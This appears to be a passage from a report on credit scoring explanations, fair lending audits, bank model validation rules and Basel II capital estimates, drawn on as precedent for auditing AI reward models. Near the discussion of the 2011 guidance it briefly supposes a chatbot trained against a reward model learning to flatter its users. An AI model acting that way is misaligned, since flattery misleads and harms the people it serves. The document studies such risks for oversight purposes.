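A simple model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each of these carries only part of the weight, so changing one has little effect on the score. Changing one alone also produces a combination of values that no real person could have. Someone who pays off a credit card lowers their current balance, their utilisation and, over the following months, their average utilisation. A test that changes only the current balance will underestimate how much paying off the card would help.

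This also explains an apparent conflict in the fidelity results. On the complex models, people who resembled a rejected applicant on the four positive-SHAP features were nearly always rejected too, yet improving those features seldom led to approval. The similar applicants were real people, who tended to share the applicant's other weaknesses, while improving the four features left hundreds of related ones unchanged. Blattner and Spiess conclude that a named feature should be read as standing for the features correlated with it.

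Reward models are likely to have the same problem, because longer answers also tend to be more detailed and more carefully formatted. An audit that identified length as the reason for a high score could be singling out one of several correlated features. Developers have an advantage over loan applicants because they can retrain the model instead of changing 62 things about themselves.

The usability results have several limitations. The 3,000 applicants were a random sample of everyone whom XGBoost rejected, and some were so far from the cut-off that no realistic change would have helped. A 10% cut-off is also more lenient for some models than for others, which makes them harder to compare. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, so no one could translate the results into the phrases that applicants see or test what a finished notice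 would have said.

Blattner and Spiess also warn against treating their findings as a case against complex models. In their view, the difficulty arises because in the real world one action affects many things at once, and a simple model avoids it only by leaving most of those things out. That is a fair defence of using a complex model to predict defaults, but it is less help to an applicant, who still receives four reasons that probably won't be enough.

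### Choosing reasons that an applicant could act on

A lender could instead choose reasons according to what would change the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) proposes giving each feature a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In the paper's example, the applicant is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so two of the three possible changes work and the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

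Cheon and colleagues calculated these scores on three public datasets and checked whether ordinary SHAP and LIME reasons included any feature with a score above zero. The table shows their results for 5,842 people in a dataset released by the credit scoring company FICO, as percentages of the applicants each model rejected.

| Rejected applicants | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Could be approved by changing one feature | 41.0% | 25.3% |
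| Would have to change two or more | 36.8% | 21.6% |
| Could not be approved whatever they changed | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| Received a SHAP reason that would work on its own | 22.7% | 17.7% |

Under the logistic regression, 77% of the SHAP explanations contained no feature that would have been enough by itself to reverse the rejection. For 59% of the rejected applicants, no such feature existed, so SHAP could not have named one. Among the other 41%, SHAP named one for a little over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, helped only modestly, and 70% of the SHAP explanations still contained no feature that would have been enough.

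The more complex model left more people without any path to approval in this dataset, but this is not true of every dataset. In another, with about 120,000 borrowers and 23 features, 15.6% had no path under logistic regression, compared with 11.5% under XGBoost and 0.2% under a random forest, which also combines many decision trees. This supports Blattner and Spiess's reluctance to blame complexity itself.

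Naming the right feature may not be enough, because US lenders need not state in their notices how much to change it or even in which direction. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit and whom XGBoost would have approved at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. An applicant told that income was a reason for rejection would naturally try to raise it. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations in this part of the study included even one feature that, if changed alone in the direction people would expect, would lead to approval at every value past some threshold.

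Responsiveness scores depend on assumptions about what people can change. Cheon and colleagues ruled out only impossible changes, such as getting younger, so a score is an upper limit on how useful a reason would be. The scores also measure the effect of changing one feature at a time, so they give no reasons to people who need to change two. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning those people that no single change is enough. If no set of changes would get someone approved, they suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developer or regulator.

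A US lender could not lawfully do that instead of giving reasons, because it must disclose every principal reason, including those the applicant cannot change. But it could send a second list with the principal reasons, and a regulator could use the same calculation to find models that permanently exclude certain applicants.

### What is known about the people who receive notices

There is little evidence about how well credit explanations work for the people who receive them, and much of it is indirect. CNN Money's *denied credit* (2014) reported a survey of 200 lenders by VantageScore, a credit scoring company. More than three quarters of the lenders worried that consumers did not understand the disclosures, and only 10% thought their customers understood the reason codes well. One code read "Your worst bankcard or revolving account status is delinquent or derogatory", meaning that a payment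 on some account was at least 30 days late. Only 10% of the lenders translated the disclosures into Spanish.

The survey recorded what lenders believed about their customers, and VantageScore had an interest in the result because it had launched a website explaining the codes. A later survey asked consumers directly. Of 2,199 cardholders, 63% said they did not clearly understand credit limit decisions, according to *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, from the trade publication PYMNTS. Many of them would never have received an adverse action notice, so the figure is weak evidence on whether notices help.

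Neither survey followed rejected applicants to see whether they disputed an error or later qualified for credit. Comparing people who received reasons with similar people who didn't would also be hard, because the law entitles every rejected applicant to reasons. Researchers could learn more by working with a lender to randomly vary the wording or choice of reasons, then checking the applicants' credit files a year later.

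### The record on the law's three purposes

None of these studies measured whether the duty to explain has made lenders discriminate less. The fidelity results show that a lender can learn a good deal about what drove a rejection, even from a complex model. However, SHAP tools agreed on fewer than half of the reasons under complex models, so a lender that wanted to hide its real reasons could try several tools and send the most innocent-looking list. A regulator would have a better chance of catching this than any one applicant if it compared the reasons given to thousands of applicants and reran the tool.

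Credit explanations have been least successful at educating people. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, telling people where their credit status was deficient would have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". The reasons given can identify those deficiencies and still be poor advice. In both technical studies, acting on the few features that a standard tool named usually did not lead to approval. The limited evidence about recipients also suggests that many do not understand the wording.

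Correcting errors is a more modest goal, since an applicant can spot a mistake in their file without knowing how the model works. Much of the help may come from another part of the notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that when a lender relied on a credit report, the applicant has 60 days to get more details of the negative information in it. The reasons are useful mainly as a hint about where to look, and they can leave out the error, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example of a misreported utilisation figure that never makes it onto a two-reason notice. Researchers could measure how often this happens by putting a false entry into the files of applicants who would otherwise have been approved and counting how many of the resulting notices list it. Neither Blattner and Spiess nor Cheon and colleagues ran that test.

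## What examiners and monitors found in lenders' scoring models

Government examiners can test a lender's own model, which researchers seldom get to do. In its January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights*, the CFPB described what its examiners, working with data scientists, had recently found at credit card and auto lenders.

### The January 2025 examinations

Some of the auto lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs, including many that lenders have not traditionally used to score credit. The lenders had no process to ensure that someone adequately reviewed each input for discrimination risk before it went into a model. They kept an input if their analysis suggested it improved accuracy at all, and did not require anyone to measure the improvement. They had no clear business justification even for the inputs they had identified as the best predictors of protected traits.

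The auto lenders also had not checked that their method of choosing reasons for adverse action notices produced accurate reasons. Examiners ordered them to test and validate the method. The CFPB had set out that requirement in its 2022 circular, which it withdrew four months after publishing these findings.

At the card lenders, Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants in approvals and pricing, and some of the scoring models contributed to the gaps. The examiners then looked for alternative models, using open-source software that adjusts a model to shrink the gaps between groups. They kept each lender's learning algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully and predict about as well as the original.

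Examiners ordered the card lenders to search for such alternatives themselves. The lenders also had to document the business need each model served, how they measured whether it met that need, and why they chose it over the alternatives.

The CFPB did not name the lenders, and it used the plural even where a finding might concern only one firm. It gave no figures for the gaps or accuracy, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were or what counted as comparable accuracy. The card lenders had begun developing search processes, and examiners were still reviewing the auto lenders' new policies and validation reports. The CFPB has not published the results.

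### How a proxy test works

At the time, regulators recognised two kinds of discrimination in scoring models, either of which can occur without the other. Disparate treatment includes using a protected trait, or a close proxy for one, as an input. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, even though a less harmful practice could meet the lender's legitimate needs just as well. Lenders use proxy tests to look for disparate treatment and search for less discriminatory alternatives to address disparate impact.

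Upstart, an online lending platform, let an outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, run both kinds of test on a working model and publish the methods. The machine learning model used data about applicants' education as well as their credit records. The monitor's second report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), explains how the firm tested for proxies.

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race, so the tester first has to estimate which group each applicant belongs to. The monitor used probabilities based on surnames and addresses, so someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. It estimated sex from first names and calculated age from dates of birth.

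Next, the tester trains a new model to predict the protected trait from the lender's inputs. If this model does much better than guessing, some of the inputs may be proxies for that trait. The table combines the 2021 results for race with results for sex and age from the monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the model finds more of a group's members and mislabels fewer other people as members.

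| Trait predicted | Guessing from group sizes | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor concluded that the inputs predicted race and sex poorly but age well. The conclusion about sex is a matter of judgement, since the logistic regression improved on guessing by about a tenth of the scale. But when the monitor ranked the individual inputs by how well they predicted each trait, none passed its threshold for race or sex, while several did for age.

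An input can predict age and still have a legitimate use. The length of someone's credit history, for instance, helps predict both their age and how they handle debt. To test whether the suspect inputs did more than predict age, the monitor trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those aged 62 or over, with and without those inputs each time. An input that only distinguished old from young would be useless within a single age group. Removing the suspect inputs made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one of the groups, so the monitor concluded that the inputs were not merely proxies for age.

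The monitor still recommended making some inputs that can indicate age less precise. For example, a lender can treat every credit history of ten years or more as exactly ten years, so that the model can't use that input to distinguish a 45-year-old borrower from a 75-year-old. Upstart already did something similar, and the monitor advised it to set a lower ceiling for unusual inputs such as the year of an applicant's latest degree.

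These tests examine a model's inputs, but a machine learning model also combines inputs internally. Two inputs that each reveal little about race might reveal a lot together, and Relman Colfax said it could not rule out such proxies. This limitation would matter even more for a reward model, which takes free text as input.

### How a search for an alternative works

The first step in the search is to measure the gap between groups. For approvals, the usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor looked for alternatives whenever the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was too large to be explained by chance. US employment regulators use a looser threshold of 0.80 as a rule of thumb.

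The tester then trains many versions of the model, leaving out different combinations of inputs and changing the training settings, and measures each version's gap and accuracy. In this invented example, accuracy is the percentage of the time the model ranks a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Accuracy |
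|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 82.0% |
| A, without one input | 60% | 51% | 0.85 | 81.8% |
| B, without four inputs | 60% | 55% | 0.92 | 80.5% |

Suppose the current model's accuracy typically varies by half a point from one set of borrowers to another. Model A is only 0.2 points less accurate, so the lender would be unlikely to notice the difference, and it would approve 15 more Black applicants. Model B would approve 35 more but is 1.5 points less accurate. Under the monitor's approach, the lender should adopt Model A even though its ratio is still below 0.90.

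Such alternatives can exist because the inputs to credit models overlap heavily. If a lender removes one measure of card debt, another can provide much of the same information, but the model may approve a somewhat different set of people.

An alternative model may help one group and harm another. In an example from Relman Colfax, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor's rules allowed this change because the ratio for women stayed above 0.90, whereas a rule against any deterioration would have blocked it. The rules did not allow an alternative that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90, significantly lowered a ratio that was already below 0.90, or predicted risk much less accurately for another group.

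### What the monitor could see at Upstart

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges and colleges with many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but before any monitoring began, it switched from grouping colleges by average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average income as other colleges. The monitor tested only the adjusted model, so its reports do not show how much these changes helped.

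Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, then agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as monitor. Under their contract, the Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million of the costs. To protect the monitor's independence, the contract did not let the fee depend on the findings or let Upstart dismiss the monitor without good cause. All the parties could comment on drafts, but the monitor made the final decisions.

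The monitor could use loan-level data and whatever other information it needed for its tests. Upstart could withhold source code and details of its algorithms, except details the monitor considered reasonably necessary. Public reports could not include Upstart's specific test results.

The monitor built a replica of Upstart's main model and used it to search for alternatives. Promising ones then had to be retrained in Upstart's own system to check that the results held. For the tests on race, the monitor mostly did not know what the inputs were, because generic labels replaced their names. The monitor, Relman Colfax, said in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), that the confidentiality safeguards had made testing much slower than it would have been inside the company or for a regulator.

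The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022. Upstart called such gaps an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Relman Colfax had not accused Upstart of breaking the law, and said that a gap this large for at least one group was not unusual in its experience with other credit models.

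The search produced two alternatives of interest, which the monitor called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's model. The error score is Upstart's confidential measure of how badly a model predicts repayments, and a higher score is worse.

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
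| Expected profit for the banks and investors funding the loans | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Models 2 and 4 would both have narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor considered Model 4 too inaccurate but would probably have recommended Model 2. By the time the monitor finished testing, Upstart had replaced the original model, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

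### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It adopted the 0.90 threshold and improved its testing before each model update. But it rejected the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative model was accurate enough, and the two sides never resolved the dispute.

Suppose the current model has errors of 90, 100 and 110 on three sets of borrowers, and an alternative has errors of 95, 105 and 115. Upstart compares the models on each set, so it would reject the alternative, which is worse by 5 every time. The monitor estimates how much the current model's average error might vary with a different sample. The standard error, a common measure of that variation, is about 5.8 here. The alternative's average error of 105 is within 5.8 of the current model's 100, so the monitor would treat the alternative as good enough.

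Upstart's method is better for identifying the more accurate model, because a difficult set of borrowers tends to raise both models' errors. But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, the monitor trained a baseline and an alternative mostly on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This is only suggestive, because the monitor used a simplified version of Upstart's model and had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

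Upstart also argued that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. An estimated 3.6% fall in those investors' expected profit would support that argument, but the estimate assumes that Upstart's existing model predicts repayments perfectly, so any model that disagrees with it will tend to look worse.

One weakness of the monitor's rule is that the amount of accuracy a lender must give up depends partly on how many subsets of the data the test uses. The allowance was 10 points with the monitor's five subsets, but would have been about 5 with the 15 that Upstart used. A limit based on the cost to the business, agreed before the search, would avoid this problem. Developers looking for a less biased reward model would also need to decide in advance how much accuracy they were willing to lose.

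Relman Colfax warned in the final report that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative model if it has to match the current one exactly, and that testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart said its own stricter approach could still reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

### The 2026 rule and what states still enforce

The legal reason for lenders to search for alternatives was the "effects test", which made disparate impact a form of discrimination under Regulation B. The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, which states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the ban on proxies now covers only those that a lender designs or applies intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected trait.

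The CFPB's main reason for the rule was that the regulation had to match the wording of the Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), the CFPB contrasted the Act with statutes that do permit tests based on effects, such as the Fair Housing Act. Acting director Russell Vought also presented the rule as part of the administration's campaign against diversity policies.

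The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) replies that regulators and courts had read the Act to cover disparate impact for 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times during that period without objecting. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and the Center argues that the Supreme Court found disparate impact liability in similar language in employment law. Other critics told the CFPB that discrimination would become much harder to challenge as lenders relied more on AI. Evidence of intent usually comes from emails and similar documents, which may not exist when a model learned a harmful pattern from data.

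The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, arguing that it conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB failed to follow proper procedure. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, is one of the firms representing the Alliance. The case was pending when the National Consumer Law Center described it in mid-2026, and the Alliance had not asked the court to suspend the rule during the lawsuit.

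Under the new rule, federal examiners could no longer use the effects test to order the searches they required of card lenders in 2025. Adverse action notices must still be accurate. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, and several states, including California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, have their own strong credit discrimination laws.

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. One input was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. The state also accused Earnest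 of sending inaccurate adverse action notices and of training its models on arbitrary human decisions. Reward models could also be trained on arbitrary decisions, since they learn from human raters.

Earnest agreed to stop using the default-rate input, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The case relied on both state consumer protection law and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*. A similar case brought now would have to rely more on state law.

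### What outsiders added

The card lenders could have found better models with free software, but they had not searched adequately before examiners ran their own search. Upstart's own figures already showed a large approval gap for Black applicants. The monitor searched for alternative models and argued publicly about how accurate they needed to be. In both cases, outsiders needed enough access to train and compare models, which a written description would not have given them.

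Lenders may also find such problems themselves, because a lender that quietly fixes its model has little reason to announce it. Not every discovery required elaborate testing. For example, examiners could learn that auto lenders had not validated their reasons by asking to see the validation.

Finding a better model was also not enough to get a lender to use it. CFPB examiners could order changes, at least while the law supported them. Upstart had agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but its contract barred the other parties from going to court to enforce that promise. If Upstart refused, those parties could only end the agreement and regain their right to sue over discrimination.

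## How banks validate models, and what changed in 2026

The auto lenders that CFPB examiners faulted in 2025 had never validated their method of choosing reasons. Large US banks have a general procedure, called model risk management, for validating models of every kind, from credit scores to measures of trading risk. For 15 years its main text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2.

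This procedure is the closest precedent in banking for a pre-training audit, because it puts a review between building a model and using it.

### From purpose to revalidation

Suppose a bank wants a new model to predict which credit card applicants will default. Under the 2011 guidance, the model's developers should first write down what it is for. They should justify their choice of data, explain the method and its weaknesses, and compare it with alternatives. They should also test the model on ordinary and extreme cases to find out where it stops working. The bank should enter the model in an inventory of all its models, including those still in development and those recently retired. The entry should record the model's purpose and inputs, any restrictions on its use, who is responsible for it and when its validations are due.

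People who did not build the model and have no stake in the result should validate it before anyone uses it. If they find serious problems, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits, until the developers fix those problems. For example, the bank might let the card model score only people with at least two years of credit history, because the data included few others. If the bank lacks the data for a proper validation, it should tell the model's users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls.

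After approving a model, the bank monitors it, reviews it at least once a year and validates any material change before introducing it. The agencies also worried about misuse, since a sound model can fail on a product it was not designed for. By the same logic, a developer would have to revalidate a reward model after retraining it on new comparisons, or before using one trained on chat answers to grade code.

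### Three kinds of evidence

Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness by asking whether its design makes sense. They read the developers' documents, question the choice of inputs and check that the data represent the people the model will score. They can also change an input slightly to see how far the output moves. A large jump suggests the model is unstable. Changing several inputs together can reveal interactions the developers did not expect.

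Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what later happened. Its strictest form, back-testing, uses data from a period that wasn't used to build the model. Suppose the card model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new borrowers will default within a year. If the prediction is right and defaults are independent, there is a 95% chance that between about 173 and 227 borrowers will default. The bank should investigate if 260 do. The developers may have left out an important factor, or a recession may have pushed many borrowers into default together. The bank needs a separate test of how well the model ranks people, because a model can put borrowers in the right order and still understate everyone's risk.

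Developers usually hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it. The agencies considered this test an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing. The held-back records come from the same source as the rest, so they can have the same faults.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the data feeds still work, that nobody has changed the code without permission and that the model still suits its customers and market. It also tracks overrides, which are cases where staff overrule the model. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve on the model's results, the model probably needs revision. Benchmarking, another part of monitoring, compares the model's results with those of a different model, such as a credit bureau's. A difference between them does not show which model is wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. The agencies warned that closely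 matching results could give a bank false comfort.

### Effective challenge, documentation and bought-in models

The 2011 guidance calls good criticism of a model "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and if their pay rewards careful criticism. They need enough technical skill to understand the model and enough authority to get it changed. One sign of influence is a record of models that the bank altered or restricted after validation.

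A model's users can criticise it too, but their criticism tends to be one-sided because, as the agencies noted, users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A trading desk, for example, will complain sooner about a model that overstates its risk than about one that understates it.

Documentation should let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, its limits and which assumptions matter most. Developers who know a model well may not see the point of writing this down, so the agencies told banks to give them incentives to do it. Validators should document their work too, including the weaknesses they found.

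A bank that buys a model must still validate its own use of it. The vendor should supply test results, evidence of how it developed the model, and a description of the model's limits. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank has to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, comparing the model with others, and tracking results among its own customers. An AI developer that downloads someone else's reward model, or pays for another company's language model to grade answers, is in much the same position.

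### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and all three kinds of evidence. But the agencies now mostly describe a step as "sound practice" instead of writing that banks "should" take it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All banks under the agencies, with less expected of those that use models little | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
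| Non-compliance | Banks had to meet "supervisory expectations" | Draws no supervisory criticism in itself |
| Use before validation | Possible with other controls if data are lacking | Also possible for an urgent business need |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Checking the design | Documented theory, compared with alternatives | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models |
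| Tests during development | Held-back data cannot replace back-testing | Can count as a form of outcomes analysis |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Despite their promise not to criticise, the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who found an unvalidated model would therefore have to show one of those outcomes, not just the missing validation.

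For complex models, it is reasonable to accept interpretability measures in place of theory, because no economic theory explains why a model with hundreds of inputs weights them as it does. But explanation tools often gave conflicting results in Blattner and Spiess's tests, and a benchmark can be wrong. A validator who relies on an explanation tool or a benchmark needs to show that it works for the model under review.

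The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance has no section on credit scoring, so those models now fall under the same general principles as other models. The change did not affect lenders' duty to give accurate reasons.

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing quickly. They told banks to rely on their existing risk management for these tools. The OCC said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on how banks use AI, so this gap may be temporary.

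### Whether a reward model would count as a model

Neither text applies to AI developers that aren't banks, but their definitions help show whether model risk management suits reward models.

The 2011 guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be qualitative as long as the output is a number. A scalar reward model easily fits this definition, because the Bradley–Terry formula is a statistical theory of what the differences between its scores mean.

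The 2026 guidance limits its definition of a model to "complex" methods, and a reward model is complex enough to qualify. It is less clear whether the guidance's exclusion of generative AI covers reward models, because the agencies do not define the term. Developers usually build a scalar reward model from a generative language model, but the result outputs a number instead of text. A bank could reasonably classify it as one of the "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" that the agencies kept in scope. The policy trained against it does write text and would be out of scope, so a bank that trained its own chatbot could have guidance on validating only the reward model.

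Rubric graders are harder to classify because their scores come from marks that a language model writes. If that makes a grader generative, two graders that do the same job could be classified differently because they produce their scores in different ways.

The 2026 text also describes model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences of any kind, including damage to a bank's reputation. The broader 2011 definition suits reward models better, because a chatbot that learns to flatter its users might harm them long before it costs the developer any money.

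### The model that JPMorgan approved

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Its chief investment office measured the position's risk using value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 95 trading days out of 100. That January the office breached both its own value-at-risk limit and the bank-wide one. Its analysts had decided the existing model overstated risk, and the office hurriedly adopted a new one.

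The new model immediately halved the portfolio's measured risk. This ended the office's breach and let it make much riskier trades, according to the Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). The bank also should have gotten the OCC's approval for the model but did not.

JPMorgan's internal reviewers of the model found that staff calculated value at risk on spreadsheets and that the process was "error prone", according to the finance magazine CFO. A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported, from the bank's own account of the loss, that one spreadsheet formula contained an error that lowered the measured risk. The formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a rate rises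 from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average gives 9.5%, but dividing it by the sum gives 4.8%.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank decided within months that the new model was inadequate and went back to the old one (quoted in Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle*). By April 2013 the bank had adopted at least its fourth formula for the portfolio since January 2012, according to *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news story reposted by Better Markets.

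The reviewers were competent enough to notice a serious weakness but had too little influence to make the bank fix it first. CFO also reported that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the investment office. The 2011 guidance was nine months old when the office switched models. It warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk and told banks to test a revised model and its predecessor against actual results.

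Two of the 2026 changes look unwise in light of this case. An office in breach of its limits could easily have claimed an urgent business need for a new model. The agencies also excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic from their definition of a model. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count because it relied on statistical theory, but one of its faults was an error in that kind of arithmetic. The case suggests that auditors of reward models need the power to stop a training run until the developer fixes the problems they found.

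### What happened when estimates set capital requirements

The international rules called Basel II provide better evidence of how well validation usually works than one bank's failure does. From 2007, they let German banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against a loan. Capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it. A lower estimate of a borrower's chance of default meant a lower capital requirement.

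Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to validate it every year. Of the 1,603 banks studied in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), 45 chose this approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans. They moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital and others whose estimates did not yet. The table shows figures for the 45 banks from an earlier version of the paper (Behn et al., 2015).

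| Loans from 2008 to 2012 | Estimates set capital | Estimates did not yet count |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

On average, the banks underestimated defaults only on loans where a low estimate saved them capital. They also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk, although data on interest rates were available for only a small share of the loans.

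The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. A bank's estimate was 22–29% lower if it affected the bank's capital. For a typical firm, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

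The underestimates were largest where the banks had the most to gain. Capital requirements depend on a loan's risk weight, the percentage of the loan that counts when a regulator adds up a bank's risks. In an example from the 2015 version, cutting the estimated chance of default from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, but cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers it by only 8. The banks underestimated defaults most for firms with low estimated chances of default. Banks that were short of capital also tended to report lower estimates.

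There was no sign that banks simply edited the numbers, since the estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new approach. But the models underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

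One possible explanation is that banks made more loans to firms whose risk the model underestimated. A validator who tested the model on older loans would not have predicted this. An auditor of a reward model has a similar problem, because reinforcement learning will produce answers unlike those available before training.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in American data. It compared 15 very large banks' risk estimates from 2010 to 2013, covering 14,870 loans and credit lines that several banks had funded together. The banks were judging the same borrowers, so their estimates should have been similar. But one bank's estimates averaged 25% below the group's median, while another's averaged 69% above it.

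Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimated chance of default 0.07 percentage points lower. Across loan portfolios, the gap in these estimates between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk weight by about a third. The relationship was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where banks have more hard information and so less room for judgement.

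Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates with each other, so they could not tell whose were accurate. Some of the banks were also still waiting for regulators to approve their models. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large differences among the estimates of nine US banks, but only a few of the banks were systematically high or low. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect honest differences in judgment. The German study is stronger evidence of bias because it compares the estimates with actual defaults.

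### The failures that validation prevented

These studies mostly concern models that banks had already put to use. A bad model that validators reject never causes a loss that outsiders could investigate, and the bank has little reason to publicise the rejection. The evidence therefore makes validation look less useful than it is.

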